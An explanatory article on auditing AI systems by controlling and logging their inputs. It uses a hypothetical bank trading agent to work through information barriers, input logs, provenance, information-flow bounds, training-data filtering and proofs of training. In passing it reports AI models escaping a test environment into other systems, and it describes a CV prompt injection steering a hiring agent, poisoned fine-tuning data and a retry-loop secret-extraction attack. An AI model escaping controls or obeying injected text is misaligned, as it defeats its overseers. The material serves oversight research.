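# Auditing AI by controlling what it sees: information barriers, input logs and data provenance

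## What it means to audit an AI by its inputs

Input control means overseeing an artificial intelligence system by deciding, recording and checking what information reaches it. It is one way to carry out an audit, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed in advance. Much of the technical work on auditing AI studies how a system responds to queries or what happens inside it as it computes. Input control starts earlier, with the files, feeds, messages and databases the system draws on.

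A bank might have one business that advises companies on mergers and another in which an AI agent trades shares with the bank's own money. The merger advisers learn that a client plans to buy a listed rival, and at what price, weeks before the public does. The agent buys shares in the rival three days before the client announces its bid, and their price jumps on the announcement. Until then, the bid was inside information, meaning material nonpublic information about a security, on which people under a duty of confidence may not trade. A regulator asks the bank how it knows that the agent did not trade on this information.

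The case is hypothetical, and human traders think agents that could do their job are still some way off, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). But the parts already exist. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that read market data, write investment theses, size positions and place orders, some of them with real money.

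The bank has three ways to answer. It could use interpretability, the study of a model's internal numbers and activity to learn how it reaches its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user has identified as conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against the flattery than many harmless sample conversations. An auditor could look for traces of a takeover bid in the same way, though Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and still under development.

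The bank could also test the agent's behaviour by running it through invented markets and checking whether it tends to buy shares in companies shortly before someone bids for them. The bank would learn much more from a bad result than from a good one, because no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will act on untried inputs unless the auditor adds further assumptions. Asking the agent why it bought the shares doesn't help much either. Ren and colleagues rank evidence in five levels, as a financial auditor would, and put the agent's own explanation at the lowest, the same level as what a company's managers say about their own accounts.

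Or the bank could show that the secret bid never reached the agent by any route, in which case the purchase cannot have depended on it. Computer scientists have an exact form of this claim. The bank wouldn't need a theory of how the model makes decisions, but it would need a complete list of the routes by which the bid could have reached the agent.

### How information gets into a model

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components. The bank's agent is a system in this sense because it is a language model inside ordinary software that fetches data for the model and passes on its orders.

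The model computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model over a vast body of text and adjusts the weights a little at each step so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as good analyst reports or simulated trades scored for profit. When training ends, the weights stop changing. A fact from the training text may remain in them, but nobody can look it up like a row in a table.

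When a model is in use, it works from its weights and its context, which is the material that the surrounding software assembles for each request. The context includes the prompt, which is the instructions and questions that people write. In retrieval, a search program finds passages in a document store that seem relevant and pastes them into the context. With tools, the model writes out a request, perhaps for a share price, and the software runs the lookup and pastes in the result. Memory works in much the same way. In the experiments of *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent kept notes about a user in a text file, and in later sessions the software inserted that file before the task as an ordinary message, with a line identifying it as coming from earlier sessions.

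A channel is any route by which information reaches a model. For the bank's agent the main ones are these.

| When it acts | Channel | How the bid could get in |
|---|---|---|
| In training | General training data | A leaked document sits on a website that the model's developer copied |
| In training | Fine-tuning data | The bank adapts the model on a folder of research notes, and someone has filed a deal memo there |
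| In use | Prompt and standing instructions | A trader mentions the rumour of a deal while setting the agent a task |
| In use | Data feeds and retrieval | The search program indexes a draft merger contract |
| In use | Tool results | A calendar lookup returns a meeting between the client and the rival's board |
| In use | Stored memory | The agent saved a note weeks ago, when its permissions were wider |
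| In use | Messages from other agents | An agent that works for the merger desk sends a summary of its week |

People built all of these routes on purpose, but information can also travel by a side channel, a route nobody meant to carry it, such as a trading limit that the compliance department changes on the day the bid comes in. The agent may also work out some or all of the secret from data it is allowed to use, which are called a proxy for the secret.

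The division between training and use matters because a control on one does not restrict the other. Researchers constantly face this problem when they backtest trading agents, that is, test them on past data. An agent making a decision as of March 2023 must not have news from April 2023. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a researcher can restrict every retrieved document to the correct dates and still have a model whose weights encode what happened next. They reviewed 18 papers on trading with language models. The timing of inputs was relevant to 14 of them, and all 14 documented it only in part. Exposure through training was relevant to 16, of which five gave partial information about it and eleven gave none. Xu and colleagues picked the papers by hand, so the counts do not estimate how common these gaps are across the field. The gaps do not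 prove that information leaked, but they leave readers unable to tell what information the agents had.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a benchmark that reveals what agents know from training by withholding most other sources of information. The agents trade Chinese shares, and the only information they get about the companies is price and volume histories and figures computed from them. They see no news or company filings. If an agent's reasoning mentions a brand or an industry, that knowledge must have come from training.

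If the model's developer finished training before the client thought of the bid, the general training data cannot contain it, and the bank can rule out the largest channel on the list by date alone. But the bank has to know which model was running. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update the models they host, so the version that a bank examined and approved may not be the version that placed the order.

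### Barriers, logs and provenance records

Input control has three instruments, and each answers a different question about the purchase.

An information barrier, which banks also call an ethical wall, is a rule or mechanism that keeps given information from a given person, desk or model. In the example, a barrier affects whether the agent could have known of the bid. The deal files might sit on a server for which the agent has no credentials, and the search program might skip them. After experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere, unnamed sources told Reuters (2026), in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, that some US banks were restricting their own agents' credentials, keeping passwords and records out of the agents' reach, and isolating test environments from daily operations.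 The banks wanted to stop agents from doing damage, but withholding credentials also helps stop them from trading on secrets.

An input log records what the agent received: the context for each decision, the documents and tool results in it, and the time each arrived. A barrier defines what the agent should not be able to receive, but if someone misconfigures it, the log still records what got through. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) separates prospective audits, which test a system before release or on situations that have not arisen, from retrospective audits, which examine what it did. The regulator's letter calls for a retrospective audit, so the bank must already have the log because it cannot later collect inputs it failed to save. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) observes that the assembled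 context usually disappears with the request unless the software stores it.

A provenance record gives the origin and history of a piece of data, so the bank can use it to check where the items in the log came from. An invented trade described by Ren and colleagues shows why a log is not enough. On day 1 an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that Nvidia's prospects are good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and by day 9 a loss has set off a review. A log of the day 5 order would contain the stored belief, which looks harmless. To find the fault, the reviewer has to trace the belief back to the headline and then discover that the original news source never carried it. The bank could have the same problem if its agent read an in-house note recommending the rival's shares, written by an analyst who had lunch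 with a merger adviser. Even if the barrier kept the agent out of the deal files, the log would contain what looks like an ordinary research note. A reviewer could find the problem only if the note's provenance record included the lunch.

Current practice falls well short of this. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need to reconstruct one trading decision, including time-stamped inputs, the model version, the state of memory and any human approval. They found no study in their review with all ten. The most common record is the agent's own reasoning, which is the weakest evidence of the ten. Who keeps the records also matters. Ren and colleagues rank logs from inside the firm second from the bottom as evidence, and they recommend that every stage of the investment process have at least one source of evidence that the agent does not control.

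The EU's AI Act supplies some of what is missing by requiring data governance and logging for high-risk systems, but these duties may not apply to this bank. Verma and colleagues list hiring, policing, medical devices and school grading among the high-risk uses, but not trading.

### What access an auditor needs

An outside auditor can check only what they have access to. Casper and colleagues sort this access into classes that much of the field now uses. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs, and can fine-tune it. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the system was built and deployed, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the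 results of the developer's own tests.

Black-box access would let the regulator question the bank's agent today, but it would not reveal what was in the agent's context three days before the bid. White-box access would give the regulator a copy of the weights, but not a list of the documents used to train the model or any information about the bank's document store, its permissions or the messages between its agents. In Casper and colleagues' table of the techniques each class of access allows, evaluation of data appears only under outside-the-box access.

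Input control therefore depends on outside-the-box access, specifically access to data and infrastructure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of things a company might open to an auditor. Those relevant here include system prompts (the standing instructions), summaries of training data, system logs, and walkthroughs in which the auditor follows a workflow from start to finish. Outsiders seldom get much of this from the leading AI developers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that external evaluators often have only black-box access, with limited and often unverifiable information about the model and days rather than weeks to work. Those evaluators mostly depend on the developer's goodwill, whereas a financial regulator can demand a bank's records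 and so should get more access to the bank's side of the system.

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue in *Auditing AI* that an auditor cannot tell from training data alone whether a hiring system discriminates, since the same data can produce a system that does and one that does not. They prefer access to the finished model, and Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit, a position others dispute. The argument against relying on data alone is right for questions about behaviour. But the regulator's question is whether one fact was present, and records of data can help answer that directly, even though they don't show what the agent would have done with the fact.

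Authors name the classes differently, which can cause confusion in negotiations over access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts, document stores and tool records without the weights. They count training data as part of white-box access, as do Brundage and colleagues in their glossary. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, an auditor can have all of the weights without any of the records.

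Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme does show who holds which evidence. They imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant, supplied by another company, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the document store, and can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The supplier has the weights and the fine-tuning data, and traces the fault to poisoned examples. The regulator starts with little more than the outputs, and can establish that the assistant did harm but not why. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the same point more generally, observing that no single party sees the whole of a complex AI system. If the merger bank rents its model, it can document the channels that act on the model in use and any fine-tuning it did itself. Evidence about the rest of the training has to come from the developer,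 which the regulator may have no power to inspect.

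## What control of inputs can prove

If the bid never reached the agent through any channel, the purchase cannot have depended on it. This is true of any model, even one trained to trade on every secret it can find. The proof uses a definition that computer scientists wrote for shared computers in the early 1980s and an inequality from information theory.

### Two worlds that differ only in the secret

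A system has a property called noninterference if changing a secret, with all else fixed, changes nothing that an observer of the output can see. If the secret is whether the client is planning a bid, the agent must place the same orders in any two situations that differ only in that fact.

The term "noninterference" comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), which defines it by deleting actions instead of changing a secret. The definition compares two runs of a computer, one on the full sequence of commands its users typed and one on the same sequence without any commands from one group of users. If someone outside the group sees the same output in both runs, for every possible sequence, the group does not interfere with that person. One of the paper's examples is a file that doesn't exist at the start. If the commands for creating and editing it do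 not interfere with a certain user, that user will always get the reply that there is no such file, whatever other people have done to it.

For the bank, the group is the merger desk and the outsider is the trading agent. Whether the definition holds then depends on what the bank counts as part of the system. Suppose a compliance officer reads the merger desk's files and cuts the agent's trading limit. If the officer is treated as another user, removing the merger desk's commands leaves the cut in place. The agent sees the same thing with or without those commands, so the definition holds even though the agent has received a clue. If the officer is part of the system, the cut results from the merger desk's commands and disappears when they are removed, so the definition fails. Goguen and Meseguer left out anything that users learn outside the system, but they also wrote that their approach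 applies to partly or even entirely manual systems. To get a meaningful result, the bank has to count its compliance officers as part of the system.

Language models usually choose each word at random from weighted options, so an agent can place different orders on two runs with identical inputs. The definition therefore has to require that the agent be exactly as likely to place any given order in one world as in the other. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a property of this kind holds for every program in a small language for building agents. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the language model writes in reply.

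Their theorem, like most such guarantees, lets the secret affect whether a run finishes. This leaks little if it happens once, but Garby and colleagues describe an earlier agent system in which it could happen repeatedly. A security check could block a run because of a secret, and an ordinary retry loop outside the protected part would start the run again. By adjusting each attempt, an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

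### A ceiling for any model

Noninterference allows no leaks at all, but sometimes a system has to reveal something about its secrets. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of an election, where the votes are secret but the tally depends on them. In such cases it helps to measure how much information the system reveals.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. An event with a 10% chance has only 0.47 bits, since a prediction that it won't happen will be right nine times in ten. The mutual information between two variables S and Y, written I(S;Y), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero only if the two are independent.

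Let S be the secret, which here is whether a bid is in preparation. Let X be everything the agent received through the permitted channels, W its weights, and Y its output, meaning its orders. If Y depends on S only through X and W, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X,W)

The left side, I(S;Y), is how much the orders reveal about the bid, on average. The right side, I(S;X,W), is how much the inputs and the weights together reveal about it. This is the data-processing inequality, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* has a short proof, which counts in two ways the total that X, W and Y jointly reveal about S. The first count starts with X and W, which contribute I(S;X,W). Y then adds nothing, because the model computed it from X and W and perhaps some random numbers unrelated to the bid. The second count starts with Y, which contributes I(S;Y), and X and W then add zero or more. Both counts give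 the same total, so I(S;Y) cannot be larger than I(S;X,W).

This argument doesn't depend on how the model gets from its inputs to its orders. The ceiling is the same whether the model is ten lines of code or the most capable system in the world, and whether it aims to obey the law or to make money by any means. If the right side is zero, the left side is too, and the orders are statistically independent of the bid.

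How close a model comes to the ceiling does depend on its ability. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could try every key, so under that theory an encrypted copy of the deal file could count as an almost complete leak, even though no real model could read it. In less extreme cases, a stronger model may get more out of the same inputs than a weaker one. A bank's tests might show that its agent infers nothing about the bid from its trading limit, but that result could change with the next upgrade. A ceiling calculated from the inputs would still hold after the upgrade, provided that the new weights contain nothing about the bid.

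### A trading limit that gives away a bid

Suppose that, based only on public information, there is a 10% chance on any given day that the client is preparing a bid for the rival. If the barrier is perfect, the agent's best estimate is still 10%, however well it reasons. The agent may still buy the rival's shares because of public information and get lucky, so one well-timed purchase doesn't prove a leak.

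Suppose the agent can now see its own trading limit for the rival's shares. The compliance department cuts the limit on 80% of the days when a bid is in preparation and on 5% of other days. Over 1,000 days, 100 of them with a bid, it cuts the limit on 80 of the days with a bid and 45 of the 900 without. When the agent sees a cut, the chance of a bid is therefore 80/125, or 64%. When it sees no cut, the chance is 20/875, or about 2.3%.

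If p is one of these chances, the uncertainty of the event in bits is p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| What the agent sees | Share of days | Chance of a bid | Uncertainty about the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (perfect barrier) | 100% | 10% | 0.469 bits |
| Its limit, after a cut | 12.5% | 64% | 0.943 bits |
| Its limit, with no cut | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.157 bits |

Once the limit is known, the average uncertainty about the secret is 0.125 × 0.943 + 0.875 × 0.157, or about 0.255 bits. The secret has 0.469 bits in total, so the limit carries about 0.214 bits of information about it.

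If the limit is the only clue to the bid in the agent's inputs and weights, the agent's orders cannot carry more than 0.21 bits about the bid either. An agent that buys after every cut and at no other time reaches this maximum. If it tosses a coin after each cut and buys only on heads, its orders carry about 0.09 bits.

In one row of the table, a cut raises the agent's uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.94 bits, because 64% is much closer to an even chance than 10% is. MIT OpenCourseWare works through a similar case, in which one observation increases uncertainty even though observations reduce it on average. The agent has learned something very useful but is less sure of the answer than before, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much harm a leak can do.

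### When a small average hides a serious leak

Smith makes this objection with two short programs, each of which handles a secret 32-bit number chosen at random from about 4.3 billion possibilities. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last five bits. On average the first leaks 4.2 bits and the second leaks 5, so the first is safer as measured by mutual information. Yet the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 134 million possibilities. A shared folder that gave the agent the full deal file one day in eight and stayed closed on the other days would have the same problem.

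Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much the output improves the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the chance after seeing the output to the chance before. By this measure, the program that sometimes prints everything leaks about 29 bits and the five-bit program still leaks 5, which describes the danger far better.

This measure doesn't suit the trading limit, however. Without the limit, the best guess is always "no bid", which is right on 90% of days. With it, the best policy is to guess "bid" after a cut and "no bid" otherwise, which is right on 93.5% of days. The min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.935/0.90), or less than 0.06 bits. This figure understates the risk, because a trader doesn't need to guess correctly every day, only to recognise the days that are worth trading on.

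*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure of how much a single observation reveals about a secret. The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation raises the probability of any value of the secret. Observing a cut raises the probability of a bid from 10% to 64%, so the leakage is log₂(0.64/0.10), or about 2.7 bits. On a day without a cut, it is about 0.1 bits.

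Suppose that buying a block of shares earns $30 if there is a bid and loses $5 if there isn't. At a 10% chance of a bid, buying loses $1.50 on average, so a sensible agent stays out. After a cut, buying earns $17.40 on average. Over the 1,000 days, an agent that buys after every cut earns $2,175, while one that knows about every bid earns $3,000. With these payoffs, the limit carries almost three quarters of the secret's trading value, even though it carries less than half of the secret's bits.

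Leaks also add up at different rates. A compliance tool might refuse any order priced above the client's planned offer, which could be any of 1,024 prices. An agent could find the exact price in ten queries by halving the range each time. If the tool refused only orders at exactly the offer price, ten failed guesses would still leave 1,014 possible prices. Smith's measure assigns both kinds of test the same leakage of one bit per answer, which he acknowledges is a concern. The bank therefore needs to know what an agent can ask a tool and how often, as well as how much one answer reveals.

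### What the bank has to establish first

The inequality is a theorem, but it is hard for the bank to show that its conditions hold, beginning with the condition that the list of channels is complete. Buscemi (2016), in *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*, proved that data-processing inequalities hold exactly when a system is isolated, meaning that it has no external memory. A notes file that the bank forgot to list is an external memory. The bank or the regulator can also use the inequality as a check. If the agent's orders track bids more closely than the listed inputs can account for, some condition is false, and a missing channel is an obvious possibility. The check would need data from many deals, not just one suspicious purchase.

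The agent can add to the list by running searches, opening files or asking other agents questions, and X has to include everything the agent fetched this way. A more capable model cannot get past the ceiling for a given set of inputs, but it may be better at finding new inputs. The escaped OpenAI models, for example, got into systems that were never meant to be among their channels.

Even very careful proofs of noninterference cover only a limited list of channels. *seL4 from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* presents a proof for all 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel, the core program of an operating system, which controls what the other programs can reach. The proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code are correct, and it leaves out the fine timing of the hardware, which can also carry information. The project's own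 guide, *What the Proofs Assume*, states that the hardware model misses some channels and that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute". A trading agent with web search, shared documents and human colleagues has many more channels to cover than a kernel. Software can close some of them while the agent runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by attaching labels to the agent's data.

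The weights also have to contain nothing about the bid. Training dates can prove this if training and any fine-tuning finished before the bid. The weights will still hold general knowledge, such as the fact that banks tend to restrict trading before a deal. That knowledge is not secret, but it lets the agent interpret a cut in its limit.

For the strongest result, the permitted data must not reveal the bid either. Goguen and Meseguer said that their method does not deal with people who infer forbidden information from authorised information, which they called the aggregation problem. The bank cannot rule this out by checking its documents one at a time. A calendar entry might mention a meeting about "Project Heron", and a separate list might match code names to companies. The two documents reveal the bid only when combined. Real proxies and side channels are often harder to spot than this.

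When the permitted data carry some information about the bid, the bank can claim only that the agent's inputs revealed at most a certain amount, not that the agent could not have known about the bid. To calculate that maximum, the bank needs reliable figures for the 10%, the 80% and the 5%, which would have to come from its records of past deals and limit changes. If the compliance department begins to cut limits more often before bids, the calculated maximum will be too low.

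### Not knowing and not using

An agent behind a perfect barrier may still be willing to trade on any secret it came across. The barrier only ensures that its orders don't depend on this one, and the bank would have to make the case again for the next client's bid. The agent could also do harm using only public data. It could buy far more shares than the bank can afford, mislead a customer, or move a price with orders it means to cancel.

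The inequality also helps little if the bid did reach the agent, because the right side is then the full 0.47 bits and the orders could depend on the bid completely or not at all. An agent with the deal memo in its context would still satisfy noninterference if it ignored such memos in every case, because the definition restricts outputs and not what the agent receives. But the bank could no longer prove this from its records of inputs. The bank needs evidence about channels to show that the bid could not have reached the agent, and evidence about the model to show that the agent received the bid but did not use it. It could get the latter by, for instance, running the decision again without the memo.

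Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, offer a way to measure how much a passage influences a model's output. They consider strict noninterference too strong a target for agents built on language models, because any word in the context may weakly affect any later word. Their method makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how far the probabilities of the model's next words move. In one example, an applicant hides an instruction in his CV telling an AI hiring agent to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. The hidden instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's actual hiring criteria and 16 for the remaining text.

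A low score for the deal memo would be evidence that it had little effect on the order. Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that, under certain assumptions, their score does not understate the true flow of information, but the proof applies only to small changes around one prompt. Removing the takeover memo is a large change, so the agent might have placed a different order without it even if the score was low.

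## Training data: provenance, filtering and what a model learns anyway

A barrier that keeps the deal files from the agent while it trades limits only X, the agent's inputs. I(S;X,W), the upper limit on what its orders can reveal, also depends on the weights, W. If the developer trained the model on a website that held a leaked draft of the merger contract, the agent might use the draft however well the bank guards its own files, and the input log for the purchase would look normal.

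Developers can make a trained model "unlearn" a subject by fine-tuning it to suppress that knowledge, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite many studies in which a little more fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. They conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. It is safer to keep the information out of the training data. Most research on doing so concerns knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. This is harder to filter than documents that mention a takeover bid, because much of the biology a weapon-maker needs is also in ordinary textbooks.

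### Filtering documents

A developer who filters training data classifies the documents, removes the unwanted ones, trains a model from scratch on the rest, and tests what the model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights. They aimed to keep the models from learning certain information about biological threats, and tested for it with public multiple-choice questions that stand in for the dangerous material.

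A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and passed about 92% of its documents straight away. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples read the remaining 8%, so that harmless biology texts weren't removed because of their vocabulary. Running this classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged.

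The team trained each filtered model on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and trained another model on unfiltered data for comparison. A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, but their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

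Anthropic had a weaker result with a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it cut accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filtered model kept two thirds of its advantage over chance. They also found that an accurate classifier does not always make a good filter. When they added the classifier that did best on invented test documents to one that needed less compute, the model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the invented ones. An auditor who sees only a classifier's accuracy therefore knows little about what the finished model has learned.

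### Filtering single tokens

Useful information can sit in a few words of an otherwise irrelevant document. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Removing every page with a French phrase would also have removed a lot of English text. Their filter labels each token and hides only the flagged ones. In a milder variant, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them.

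Researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion weights while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models.

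When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by flagging far more text, but the model then lost some of its other knowledge. They also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that tolerates more labelling errors. It steers what the model learns about the unwanted subject into a designated set of weights, so that a developer can remove it afterwards.

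### How quickly a filtered model relearns

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues did this with up to 300 million tokens, and their filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures how much medical text a filtered model needs to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The table gives the amount in millions of tokens.

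| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Single tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The largest model in the table trained on about 20 billion tokens, yet after document filtering it needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up. This is much less encouraging than O'Brien and colleagues' result, though a model may relearn to predict medical prose more easily than to answer difficult questions.

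In the last column, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. This raised the amount of text needed by a factor of 20 in the largest model. The model may be harder to misuse, but its finished weights now depend on the removed documents, because they were used in training. An auditor therefore can't argue from the training data that the weights contain nothing about those documents.

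Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Even if the weights have zero mutual information with the removed data, the model may relearn the subject very quickly, because someone can rescale some of the weights to speed up later fine-tuning without changing any output. Rosati and colleagues did this to a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, it correctly answered 69% of the questions it was training on, the same as the unfiltered model. Without the rescaling, the filtered model scored 59%. They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to slow relearning. But on questions kept out of the fine-tuning, the rescaled model scored 54%, compared with 45% for the filtered model without rescaling and 60% for the unfiltered one. These are averages of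 three runs that varied a lot, so filtering may still have some real benefit.

The dispute matters a great deal for models whose weights anyone can download. It matters less to the bank, because the bank has to show what the weights contained on the day of the purchase, not how fast someone could have taught the agent about the bid.

### When the removed knowledge is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their filtered models could use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the context. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it made models fail even with the answer in the context. No defence they tried withstood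 an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

In a later post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and predicts that it won't hold up as models become more capable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online search.

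The bank therefore needs a barrier while the agent is in use, even if the agent's weights contain no information about the bid. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its weights private can benefit from the fact that a filtered model can still use information it is given. The company could train a model on filtered data and connect it to a database of the removed material only for trusted users. It could then grant or withdraw access to that knowledge without retraining the model.

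### Signed records of training data

All of this assumes that the developer filtered the data as it claims. OpenAI states that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the leading companies "are incredibly secretive" about training (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025). A bank that rents a model has little evidence of how the data was filtered beyond the developer's own statements.

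A signed manifest gives others a record for checking a developer's account of its training data. The developer computes a hash of each dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that signs datasets and models this way and uses a public log to let anyone verify the signatures. If the developer later hands over a different dataset, the hashes won't match.

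The signature shows that the file is the one the developer declared, but not that the developer trained the model on it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) closes part of this gap with a platform that runs the training itself. An engineer submits the model, data and settings, and the platform records the hashes during training and issues a signed list of the inputs and outputs. The current version handles only fairly simple models of tables and images. *Atlas* (2025) adds trusted hardware, meaning processors designed to prevent the machine's owner from tampering with a program as it runs. It does not yet coordinate such hardware across the many machines that train a large model.

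### Proving which data trained a model

An auditor can also test the developer's account of the training run. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and the auditor repeats some of the steps between them. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that attackers have found ways to forge such a history with less computation than honest training requires. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a forgery should fail even if the developer uses more computation on it than on the training.

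The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints. Repeating the whole training run would cost too much, so the auditor uses three cheaper checks.

The developer must compute the starting weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the data would scramble the order, so the developer cannot start from a finished model and work backwards to an innocent dataset that would have produced it.

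The auditor then tests whether the checkpoints fit the declared order. Language models briefly overfit to whatever they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this using loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. They take the model's average loss on text it has never trained on and subtract its loss on a training document. The difference peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document and then fades. If the developer made up a checkpoint, the peak is missing. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the documents.

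Finally, the auditor repeats any stretches of training in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount. In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, this exposed a developer who had secretly mixed 5% computer code into one of 18 stretches. The new checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus the computation needed to repeat steps.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme misses small additions of data, so it can't yet detect a few copyrighted works or a planted backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. They also say it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because nobody knows that data in advance. The auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run and must see the developer's data, code and weights. Confidentiality is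 still a problem in *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, because the auditor sees the checkpoints and data for every stretch of training it repeats.

The scheme misses additions as small as a deal memo of a few pages. But the regulator, unlike an ordinary auditor, knows which document to look for, so it could measure the loss on the memo at each checkpoint and check for a sudden drop. This would work best if the developer had trained on the memo word for word and saved a checkpoint soon afterwards.

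### Newer schemes and their costs

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step instead of a few checkpoints. For each step, it stores a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and it chains the records together so that nobody can alter one unnoticed. It also repeats randomly chosen steps. An auditor can then check either that a given text was in the training data or that it was not. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by at most 19%.

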